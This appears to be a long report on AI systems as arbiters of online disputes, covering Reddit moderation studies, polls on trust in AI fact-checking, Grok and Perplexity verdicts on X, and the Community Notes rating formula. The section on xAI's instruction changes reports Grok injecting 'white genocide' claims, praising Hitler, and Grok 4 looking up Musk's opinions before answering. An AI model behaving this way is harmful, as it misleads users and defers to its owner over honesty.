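These experiments used a fictional person, John Smith, and their participants lost nothing themselves. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied people who faced real moderation on Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of separately moderated communities. It analysed 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025 and compared users' behaviour after action by a bot, a moderator's personal account or an account shared by a team of moderators.

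They estimated how likely it was that each user had withdrawn, meaning that the user posted far less afterwards, or had resisted, meaning that moderators kept having to act against the user. Everyone else counted as complying:

compliance = (1 − probability of withdrawal) × (1 − probability of resistance)

A user with a 20% probability of withdrawal and a 10% probability of resistance would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

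People were most likely to comply and least likely to withdraw after a bot took action. They were most likely to withdraw after a shared team account did, perhaps because they felt they were dealing with a faceless institution. Resistance was rare in all three groups, so the bots' advantage came mostly from fewer people withdrawing.

This is a good sign for automated moderation but weak evidence of legitimacy. Bots may handle more routine offences, such as badly formatted posts, where people mind removal less. Zhou and colleagues also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, which doesn't show which of them, if any, used a language model. A person can also follow a rule and keep posting while thinking that the moderator had no right to enforce it.

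### Explanations, appeals, human review and a say in the rules

A hearing and traceable reasoning have the best experimental support among the features that might make losing easier to accept, but participants in those experiments only read stories about someone else's loss. There is less evidence for the other features, and little of it involves language models.

In Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment, telling participants the specific reason for the removal made the process seem more transparent, raising the transparency rating from 4.9 to 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and from 4.7 to 5.3 for the human. But it had no significant effect on how fair people thought the removal was, or on the moderator's perceived legitimacy. A link to the community guidelines, which many platforms send to users, lowered ratings of the outcome's fairness by 0.28 points and trust by 0.26 compared with no explanation.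 Fairness ratings fell mainly when the moderator was an algorithm.

Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations for removing a Reddit post were associated with less resistance after routine offences. After serious offences, longer explanations could backfire, and emphatic appeals to the good of the community worked better. This pattern is tentative because only 33 of the 480 combinations they tested were statistically significant.

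Language models can give fluent reasons for any decision, tailored to the person who asks, but nobody can follow their reasoning through a flowchart as John Smith could. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of giving people reasoning they could trace, not just a reason, so their result doesn't show that a chatbot's explanation would make a loss seem fairer.

The case for appeals is stronger, but the evidence on AI is indirect. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test because it involved Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic. The researchers invited these users to talk to chatbots built on OpenAI's language models. About 12% responded, and 893 people from seven large communities took part between August 2023 and April 2024. Depending on the group, the chatbot told stories, appealed to community norms or encouraged reflection.

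Many participants talked in good faith. About 21% reflected on their behaviour to some degree, rising to 38% with the most successful approach, while 21% of conversations included some hostility. Over the next month, however, participants behaved no better than a control group that had agreed to take part but hadn't talked to a chatbot.

The chatbots were meant to reform people, not to hear appeals, so participants could talk to them but had no prospect of getting their comments back. Foote and colleagues do show that some people will talk civilly with a machine soon after a moderator has punished them, which an AI appeal would require. But the people who ignored the invitation may well have been the angriest.

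*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out what a credible appeal against an AI's decision would need. People must know that they can appeal and how. Someone impartial must reconsider the case promptly, explain the result and be able to remedy any error. For a private company, that could mean a separate appeals unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. A chatbot that reconsiders its own verdict when a user complains doesn't meet this standard. A second model from another company might come closer. But none of the experiments described here gave an AI the power to reverse a decision, so they can't show whether people who lose an appeal would accept its answer.

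A practical argument for human review is that it can correct bots' mistaken removals. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined about 4.3 million moderation actions on Reddit, of which 13.5% belonged to disputed cases. In 93% of the disputed cases where a human moderator acted after a bot, the human approved a comment that the bot had removed. This figure leaves out removals that no moderator questioned, so it is not the bots' overall error rate.

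It is much less clear whether knowing about human review makes people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. Of the 28 people in Pan and colleagues' experiment who trusted the algorithm most, only two or three said their trust depended on checks and balances or on the chance to appeal to a human. Chung and colleagues' results suggested that human involvement may even put some people off. According to Penn State, Molina and Sundar suggest emphasising human involvement to people who think poorly of machines and accuracy to people who think well of them. That might work for a product, but an arbiter that describes itself differently to each side will look dishonest once the two sides find out.

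Users may trust an AI moderator more when they have a say in its rules. In the Penn State experiment mentioned earlier, people who could add words to an AI's list for spotting hate speech and suicidal thinking trusted it as much as a human editor. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) attributes the extra trust to a greater sense of control.

But the system only flagged posts, and none of the posts belonged to the participants. Adding a word to a list is also a small part of writing a rule. It is easier to let people contribute when they broadly agree on the goal, as most do about preventing suicide. In a political dispute, Democrats and Republicans would suggest rules that contradict each other, and the arbiter would have to reject some. People whose suggestions it rejected might then trust it less than if nobody had asked them.

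## What surveys say about trust in AI as a judge of facts

Few Americans say they would believe something because an AI had checked it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a poll of 1,036 adults, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from July 29 to August 10, 2026, with funding from USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government statistics. The margin of error was about four points. Participants said how likely they were to consider information factual if it had each of 12 characteristics, including these seven:

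| Characteristic | Extremely or very likely | Moderately likely | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in data | 60% | 29% | 10% |
| Verified by scientists | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| From a non-partisan source | 39% | 41% | 19% |
| Verified by the media | 17% | 39% | 42% |
| From someone you agree with politically | 12% | 50% | 37% |
| Most people think it is true | 11% | 37% | 51% |
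| Verified by an AI bot or agent | 9% | 24% | 66% |

The list didn't include fact-checkers. The closest item was a non-partisan source, which 39% found persuasive. AI apparently received very little support, which suggests that people don't generally accept that a machine is fair because it belongs to no party.

AI came closer to the media on another question in the same poll. When AP-NORC asked how often various things are based on factual information, 16% said "always" or "often" for the results of AI chat programs and 18% for reporting from the media. That two-point gap compares with an eight-point gap on whether checking by AI or the media makes a claim believable. Perhaps people think chatbots are nearly as accurate as journalists but don't accept them as judges, or perhaps the words "AI bot" make people think of fake accounts on social media. The poll can't distinguish between these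 explanations.

Chatbots were also the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government. Only 7% of people trusted them a great deal or quite a bit, 22% trusted them a moderate amount, and 71% trusted them a little or not at all. Even so, between 2024 and 2026, the share who used them at least daily for this purpose rose from 6% to 11%, and the share who never used them for it fell from 69% to 51%. The share who didn't trust chatbots at all on this subject also fell over that period, from 61% to 41%, according to AP-NORC.

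Other polls also found low trust in AI. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,585 voters from June 1 to 4, 2026, in which 57% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers had to choose whether national news, local news, independent creators or AI chatbots were best at various tasks. Only 9% of adults picked chatbots as best at verifying facts and 10% as best at treating all sides fairly. Teenagers were about twice as likely to pick them, at 17% and 21%.

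### A small partisan gap, with low trust on both sides

The Center Square reports that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trust AI "a great deal" on politics and current events. That label is probably wrong, and the figures most likely include people who trust AI only somewhat, because 57% of voters gave the two lowest answers and almost nobody would be left in the middle otherwise. The five-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is also close to the smallest that a poll of this size could distinguish from chance.

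A larger survey found almost no partisan gap in trust in AI chatbots. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) uses an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans about how often they trusted political information from different sources. It found that 37% trusted traditional media most of the time or just about always, compared with 20% for social media and 12% for AI chatbots. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media that often, but only about a quarter of Republicans did. About one in ten people in every group trusted chatbots that often. The American Press Institute, a partner in the Media Insight Project, likewise reports that Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in national news (22% against 9%), but that the parties did not differ significantly on chatbots.

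The partisan gap in Shin's survey closed because Democrats trusted chatbots much less than traditional media, which is not much of a success for AI. Their trust was roughly 40 points lower for chatbots. Among Republicans, who should be the most open to an alternative, it was still about 15 points lower.

But that comparison may be unfair to AI because "traditional media" includes Fox News. In YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), 58% of Republicans said they got news from Fox in the past month, and no other outlet reached 25% among them. A Republican who trusts Fox but thinks PolitiFact is a Democratic operation could count as trusting traditional media, so party is a poor substitute for asking people directly about fact-checkers.

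### What two averages cannot show

None of these surveys reports the share of people who distrust fact-checkers but trust AI, which would be the most useful figure. They also don't report how many of the people who distrust journalists trust AI, although Shin's respondents answered questions about both, so the data to calculate it should exist.

Two separate averages can't fill this hole, because they don't show whether the same people gave both answers. Imagine 100 people who match Shin's overall results, so that 37 trust traditional media and 12 trust chatbots. Those 12 could be anywhere:

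| Who the 12 people are | Trust in AI among the 37 who trust the media | Trust in AI among the 63 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| All of them trust the media | 32% | 0% |
| They are spread evenly | 12% | 12% |
| None of them trusts the media | 0% | 19% |

People who distrust the media may also avoid AI, or they may be the only people who trust it. The published survey averages fit both possibilities equally well.

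These figures do limit how many people could trust chatbots but not journalists, though. At most 12 of the 63 people who don't regularly trust journalists, or 19%, regularly trust chatbots. The rest, roughly four-fifths or more, regularly trust neither.

One poll came closer to comparing the two kinds of distrust in the same people. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates gave more accurate information about political candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 36% chose the candidates, 14% chose AI, 14% said they were equally accurate, and 36% said neither was accurate. Among independents, 56% said neither. Many voters who distrusted information from candidates therefore did not trust AI either. But candidates have an interest in how voters see them, so the poll is a weak guide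 to how people would compare an AI with a fact-checker.

For *AI Chatbots for News* (2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India in October 2025, and watched them use chatbots. Most spoke well of chatbots and accused the news media of bias, commercial motives and sensationalism, a combination of views that would favour an AI arbiter. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion", and some interviewees assumed that an answer drawn from several outlets must be neutral. Others worried that chatbots were biased too.

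Interviewees were also more forgiving of chatbots than of news articles. Well over half remembered getting a wrong answer from a chatbot, but CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* reports that nobody had stopped using chatbots because of it. They corrected the chatbot and carried on. This conflicts with the idea that people abandon an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, as they did in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments. People may be more tolerant of mistakes from a chatbot they can correct than from a forecasting model that can't respond.

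The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. CNTI's *About This Study* explains that the researchers excluded anyone who used chatbots less than once a week. This left out people who had tried a chatbot, disliked it and given up.

### Why people use chatbots they say they distrust

Part of the puzzle is that the people who distrust chatbots are mostly not the ones using them. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, found that 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots. Among users the figure was 44%, and among non-users it was 17%. About 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, and the three figures fit together:

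(0.10 × 44%) + (0.90 × 17%) ≈ 20%

The overall figure therefore mostly reflects the opinions of people with little experience of getting news this way. It is less clear whether using chatbots makes people trust them or whether people use them because they already trust them. Trust should rise as use spreads if use mainly builds trust, but if trust mainly comes first, the sceptics may never try chatbots.

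Low trust doesn't stop people using other sources either. In the AP-NORC poll, 42% of people got information about the government from social media every day, but only 12% had much trust in it. Convenience explains much of this. Among people who used chatbots for news, 39% told the Reuters Institute that AI was faster than other ways of getting news, and 42% wanted more depth or explanation. One of CNTI's American interviewees called chatbots "an 80/20 source", meaning they supply 80% of the information for 20% of the effort, and warned against relying too heavily on that 80%.

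Some people use AI without choosing to, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. Even someone who tells a pollster they would never ask an AI may read these answers. Only 4% of Americans told AP-NORC that they would first use a chatbot to check news about the midterm elections, while 37% would start with an internet search. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of about 12,000 people in six countries in June and July 2025, 61% of Americans had seen an AI-written search answer in the past week.

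The wording of the questions matters as well. Trust looks much higher when people are asked about a familiar product, or about AI compared with something unpopular. In GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*, 37% of 1,501 Americans trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, compared with 31% for the US government. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, has the most flattering result of all:

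| Subject of the question | Share giving a favourable answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Information that an AI bot or agent has verified | 9% | AP-NORC, United States |
| Political information from AI chatbots | 12% | Shin, United States |
| ChatGPT | 29% | Reuters Institute, six countries |
| Reliable information from AI searches | 37% | GovTech, United States |
| AI answers in search results, among people who had seen them | 50% | Reuters Institute, six countries |
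| AI chatbots compared with one's elected representatives | 58% trust chatbots more | CIP, 70 countries |

These surveys also differed in their samples and in the level of trust they counted as favourable, so wording can't account for the whole range. YouGov's poll tests the effect of wording more directly, because the same 2,102 Americans answered both questions in May 2026. Only 6% said they had used "AI chatbots" for news in the past month, while 10% said they had used ChatGPT. Some people evidently don't think of ChatGPT when they hear the general term. But AP-NORC named ChatGPT and Claude in its question about government information and found only 7% with high trust, so the general term is at most part of the reason for the low figures.

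The results of CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* also depend on what "trust" means. The survey asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, which is closer to asking about a doctor or a friend than about a fact-checker. People rated chatbots higher than the companies that make them. This suggests that many users don't judge a chatbot by its maker in everyday use, though the experiments that warned people about ChatGPT's politics showed that such warnings can lead them to do so.

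Finally, people who ask a chatbot to check a candidate's claim may still want to make the larger decision themselves. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults from March 6 to 16, 2026. In that survey, 24% said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard, and 8% said they used them to gather material to win an argument. But 63% were uncomfortable using one to help decide how to vote in the midterms, including 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats.

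CNTI's interviewees behaved similarly. They treated chatbots as aids to their own judgment and themselves as what CNTI called the "final arbiters of truth". They rarely checked an answer that felt right, and did so mainly when the stakes were high or the answer contradicted their existing beliefs. In a political dispute, people with that habit would scrutinize an unwelcome verdict much more than a welcome one. The most common way of checking was to ask a second chatbot, which leaves the user to decide which to believe if the two disagree.

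## Chatbots asked to judge posts on X

CNTI's interviewees consulted chatbots in private and made the final judgment themselves, whereas people on X consult them in public arguments. A user replies to a post, tags @grok and asks a question, and Grok posts its answer underneath. Perplexity has a similar bot on X. According to the news site Indicator, "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it began replying to users on X in March 2025.

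Grok usually replies quickly, but it doesn't answer every post that tags it. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and found that Grok typically replied in about a minute. In *Grok in the Wild*, which covers August to November 2025, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it.

Few people see Grok's verdict on a disputed post, and the post keeps its audience. Half of Grok's replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of about 39,000 views. That should make Grok easier to tolerate than Meta's programme was, but the person whose post it judges usually didn't ask for a judgment.

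### Who asks, and about whose posts

Renault and colleagues, who also ran the survey experiment that named Grok and Perplexity, compiled the fullest record of these requests. They gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. According to Wack and Warren, a September 2026 revision of the paper gives a total of 1,555,275.

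Other studies found that fact-checking made up a larger share of Grok's work:

| Study | Period in 2025 | Sample | Share asking for a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | February to September | English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity | 7.6% |
| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November | 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok | 21.7% |

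The second row is from *Asking Grok* by Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026). Like Mei and colleagues, they used an AI model to sort the exchanges by purpose, which probably caught unusually worded requests. In all three studies, most people who tag Grok want something else, such as general information, an opinion or a joke.

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true of Perplexity. The mix of people on X can't explain this difference, because both bots work on the same platform. Grok is also the default, so a user who tags Perplexity has deliberately avoided it.

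Members of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Democrats would be expected to check their opponents' posts. Republicans may ask about their own side's posts because they doubt them, because they hope Grok will confirm them in front of critics, or because they see more posts by Republicans. Real doubt would be encouraging for AI arbiters, since it would mean that people were submitting their own side's claims to a judge, but the log can't show how often doubt was the reason.

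Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. This difference doesn't necessarily show bias, because one side may post more false claims. But a Republican who turns to Grok to get away from PolitiFact will find a similar pattern of verdicts.

### How often the verdicts are right

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They differed less sharply on the remaining third or so. A user who dislikes one bot's verdict therefore has a reasonable chance of getting a more favorable one from the other.

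To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's verdicts matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, which is the fair standard for the bots, because a bot can hardly be expected to agree with fact-checkers much more than they agree among themselves. The bots fell short of that standard by six to ten percentage points.

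Human agreement of 64% is lower than the near-perfect agreement that Lee and colleagues found between PolitiFact and Snopes after setting aside minor differences in rating. The X posts were probably also harder to judge, because professional outlets choose claims they think they can settle, while X users ask about any post they object to.

These results are for the bots of 2025, and even then the gap was small. Versions of Grok that xAI offered to software developers did better than the bot on X, and they agreed with the fact-checkers not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In the 2026 revision, which used 188 posts and three fact-checkers, Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 matched a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. On that evidence, an early 2025 model was about as good at this as another professional.

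Later models do well on simpler tasks. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several chatbots on fresh questions about the news over 14 days, and on average they answered 88.1% correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake about once in 22 questions and OpenAI's GPT-5 about once in seven. Answering a question with a definite answer is easier than judging a misleading post, so these scores are not comparable with Renault and colleagues'. According to the study, high accuracy also has a drawback, because people rely more on a system that fails 5% of the time and may not notice when it does.

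The best evidence on Grok's recent verdicts comes from Wack and Warren, who gave a Perplexity model a sample of the posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This suggests that Grok's clear verdicts are far from arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that they were right, because two chatbots can make the same mistake.

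Grok has done worst on breaking news. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war in June 2025. One AI-generated video, viewed more than 6.8 million times, supposedly showed a ruined airport in Tel Aviv. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and received 312 replies. Grok confirmed the damage in some replies and denied it in others, sometimes within the same minute. In other replies, it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

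At first, 31% of the replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If each reply was independent of the others, the chance that two people who asked would get conflicting answers on that point was

2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 43%

Giving users opposite answers about the same claim is arguably worse for legitimacy than ordinary inaccuracy, because people tolerate occasional mistakes more easily than inconsistent rulings. Grok was sometimes consistent, though. When users asked whether an Iranian general was really an Israeli agent, it replied more than 170 times that it couldn't verify the claim.

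### What the answers rest on

A reader who doubts a verdict will want to see the evidence for it. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Most of these replies fall far short of what the fact-checkers' code of principles requires.

*CommunityFact* (2026), a test of how well AI systems detect misinformation in five languages, found that Grok-4.3 supplied an average of about 22 web links with each verdict, compared with about two in human-written notes. Few people would check 22 links, but adding one or two good ones to the public reply would be an easy improvement.

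DeVerna and colleagues found that giving models PolitiFact's summaries raised their scores by 233% on average. Web search helped less reliably. It improved the scores of OpenAI's models considerably, and when those models had no summaries, 44% to 46% of their fact-checks linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Google's models rarely cited anything and did worse with search than without it.

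The OpenAI models' sources were reputable but leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues scored each website by who had shared it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democrats had to +1 if only Republicans had. The most common score was −0.3, which was PolitiFact's, but the lean remained without PolitiFact. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources were generally credible by the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites.

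This result may mean that the search tools favour left-leaning outlets, or that the outlets with the most careful reporting happen to have more Democratic readers. NewsGuard's ratings support the second explanation, but journalists produce those ratings, so people who distrust journalists won't accept them. A company could have its chatbot cite conservative outlets more often to look balanced, but the chatbot would be less accurate wherever those outlets were less reliable on the claim in question.

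Chatbots also draw on some disreputable sources. Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbots' answers, reviewed more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots. It found problems including a clear partisan lean and citations to outlets controlled by foreign states, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of those experts. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* notes that Grok also relies on posts by X users, which aren't always accurate. Grok can also draw false conclusions from accurate reporting. In DFRLab's study, it treated real news of Iranian strikes from CNN, CBS and Newsweek as evidence that another AI-generated video was authentic.

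Users also question the sources a chatbot relies on. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok. In one conversation, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, and got an answer based on data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Two questions later, the user asked whether the CDC was reliable. Grok replied that its record was strong but not flawless. An AI arbiter can't avoid questions about its sources, and any answer will look partisan to someone.

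Grok also depends on the volunteers who write X's Community Notes. Its replies about the airport video became more accurate once a note appeared under the post, and it then cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. But notes usually arrive too late to help. Of the posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample that eventually got a visible note, 85.7% had already drawn a request to Grok before the note appeared. Most disputed posts never get a note, and only 3.3% of those that Wack and Warren studied had a visible one.

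Grok may be weakening Community Notes. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator describes, compared activity on Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch with the trend beforehand. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the trend. Something else could have caused the drop, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more requests to Grok were less likely to get notes. If Grok did cause the drop, people are leaving Community Notes for a faster tool that works better when it has those notes as evidence.

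### What people do when the verdict goes against them

People have sent Grok millions of requests, but much of this use has explanations other than acceptance of Grok as a judge. Asking is free and takes a few seconds. About a quarter of the requests in Wack and Warren's sample were rhetorical or contained no question, often because the user was mocking the person who wrote the post. Mei and colleagues found that users sought support for their side of an argument in 18.9% of exchanges. One user first had Grok explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.

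Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. This figure is probably too high, because they worked from a sample of Grok's replies in which a person who had asked a dozen times could easily appear once. It is therefore weak evidence that people used Grok more out of curiosity than reliance. The difference in what one-time and repeat users asked for is more informative. Debates made up 18.6% of requests by users who appeared repeatedly and 10.3% of requests by those who appeared once, while simple verification was less common among the repeat users, so people who use Grok regularly seem to like arguing.

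An arbiter's legitimacy depends on how people respond when it rules against them, and the logs offer only limited evidence of that. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 13.5% of exchanges included a debate with Grok, and 7.9% included criticism of it, about twice the share that included praise. Most of the criticism came during debates. Some users called Grok a servant of Elon Musk. Others said that the left or the mainstream media had captured it, often because it had rejected a conspiracy theory. These users were inferring Grok's politics from its verdicts, as Vallone and colleagues' research on hostile media perception would predict. Users also praised Grok as a defender of the truth when they agreed with it.

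Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in Grok. It usually repeated its evidence when users objected, and changed its answer when they pointed out a real mistake, such as reliance on a biased source. That is roughly how a good appeal should work, except that Grok was reviewing its own answers.

*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The study compared 50 replies in which a person corrected a false claim directly with 50 in which the person used Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the direct corrections had drawn a personal attack on the person who made them, compared with none of the corrections made through Grok.

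The difference is far too large to be chance, but it has a simple explanation. The study counted asking Grok "is this true?" as a correction, and a question is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. The study also counted only insults aimed at the person, so it missed anyone who insulted Grok instead. Using a machine may well keep an argument civil, but that doesn't mean the person who lost accepted its answer.

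People who dislike a chatbot's verdict often ask again, or somebody else does. The man who posted the airport video challenged others to check it with Grok and then tagged Grok himself. Grok's answer contradicted him, and people went on asking it about the same video hundreds of times. The Quint describes a dispute in India in which a woman answered her critics with a screenshot of Grok supporting her post, and another user then asked Perplexity the same question. No verdict on X is final because anyone can get a new one within a minute, whereas a court's ruling ends a case partly because the loser can't simply get another ruling from a different court.

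Grok has an advantage over human fact-checkers because it often tells people their post is right. In Wack and Warren's sample, 51.4% of its true-or-false verdicts were "true". Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rate a claim true or mostly true, and X doesn't display Community Notes that confirm a post. Human fact-checkers mostly say that someone is wrong, and this alone could make them seem hostile to people whose side they check often. Grok confirms about as many posts as it rejects because it answers whatever people ask.

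Whether this wins Grok any goodwill is unknown. The public doesn't seem to expect it to be especially harsh. Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults to guess how often it answers "true", and the median guess fell between 45% and 54%. But none of these studies followed people whose posts Grok rejected to see whether they deleted or corrected those posts, or whether they would let Grok judge them again. That would be much better evidence of legitimacy than the number of requests.

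### How xAI has changed Grok's instructions

A user Grok rules against can reasonably suspect Musk's influence, because xAI can rewrite Grok's instructions at any time and has repeatedly done so during political controversies. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

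In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to an AFP story in The Sun Malaysia. The company said someone had instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, in violation of its policies. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and have staff monitor its replies around the clock. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who was responsible, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, but this was only a guess, since a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edits its instructions.

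Musk has also objected publicly to ordinary answers. In June 2025, Grok's answer to a user was that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. This is probably the most damaging episode for legitimacy, because nobody could call it an accident when the owner announced he would change the chatbot after disliking its answer.

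In early July, Musk said Grok had improved significantly. Its new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims and apologised on July 12. It blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, that led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Poynter thought Grok's instructions and the material it draws on had probably played a part too.

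That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this. The explanation is plausible, and it shows that a model can defer to its owner without anyone telling it to.

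None of this has made Grok a reliable mouthpiece. In a conversation that Migliarini and colleagues reproduce, a user asked why X was restricting the accounts of opposition supporters in Turkey. Grok answered that the company's compliance with Turkish demands "aligns with Erdogan's censorship goals". In early 2026, Perplexity also agreed with most of Grok's clear verdicts, which suggests that Musk's interventions hadn't moved Grok's fact-checks far from a competitor's. But that comparison covered posts on everything from war to sport, so a slant on a few questions that Musk cares about would barely have affected the result.

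The changes also make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Renault and colleagues' log runs from February to September 2025, a period that includes all of these episodes, so its averages combine verdicts that Grok gave under several sets of instructions. A fact-checking outlet can also change its methods, but it rarely does so overnight because its owner objected to an answer.

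## AI-written notes that human raters accept or reject

Grok's verdicts appear without anyone's approval, whereas human raters must approve an AI-written Community Note before the public sees it. People who think a machine has no right to judge might accept this arrangement, because the machine only suggests the note.

### How the bridging rule works

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X records as 1, 0.5 or 0. If X simply counted votes, whichever party had more raters could win every dispute. It uses a bridging rule instead, which shows a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core of the rule predicts each rating as

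predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how favourably raters treat notes in general, and leniency is how generous one rater is compared with the others. The system receives no data on which raters are Democrats or Republicans. It looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so raters who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. In practice these viewpoints match politics closely, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). When a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive and the formula predicts a better rating.

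A note's helpfulness score measures the approval that remains after the formula accounts for raters' leniency and the politics they share with the note. X shows a note if its score is at least 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" if the score is −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay in "Needs More Ratings". To be shown, a note must also have a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).

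Here are three invented notes, each with 80 helpful ratings out of 100. In this example, the overall mean is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and viewpoints are −0.5 for left-leaning raters and +0.5 for right-leaning raters.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
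| A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.5 | 0 | Shown |
| B | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.5 | −0.4 | Shown |
| C | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.2 | −1.0 | Not shown |

For note B, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0 on the left and 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6 on the right, which matches the actual ratings. A and B have the same helpfulness because each side supplied half the raters, which gives both notes an average support of 80%. They differ only in viewpoint, and B's is just within the limit. If B's raters had been closer to the centre, at −0.4 and +0.4, its viewpoint would have reached −0.5 and the note would have failed.

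Note C would easily win a simple vote, but the formula weights the two sides equally, however many raters each has, so it treats C's support as 50%. With these numbers, a note needs average support of at least 70% across the two sides and a gap of less than 50 points between them. Even if every left-leaning rater likes a note, more than half of the right-leaning raters must like it too, so each side has something close to a veto.

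The real calculation also pulls every term towards zero, and it pulls the helpfulness terms five times as hard as the viewpoint terms. A note therefore gets credit for helpfulness mainly when shared politics can't explain its ratings. The pull also holds back notes with few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten before X will show it. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes further safeguards on X, including a check for groups of raters who act together.

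### How AI note writers joined

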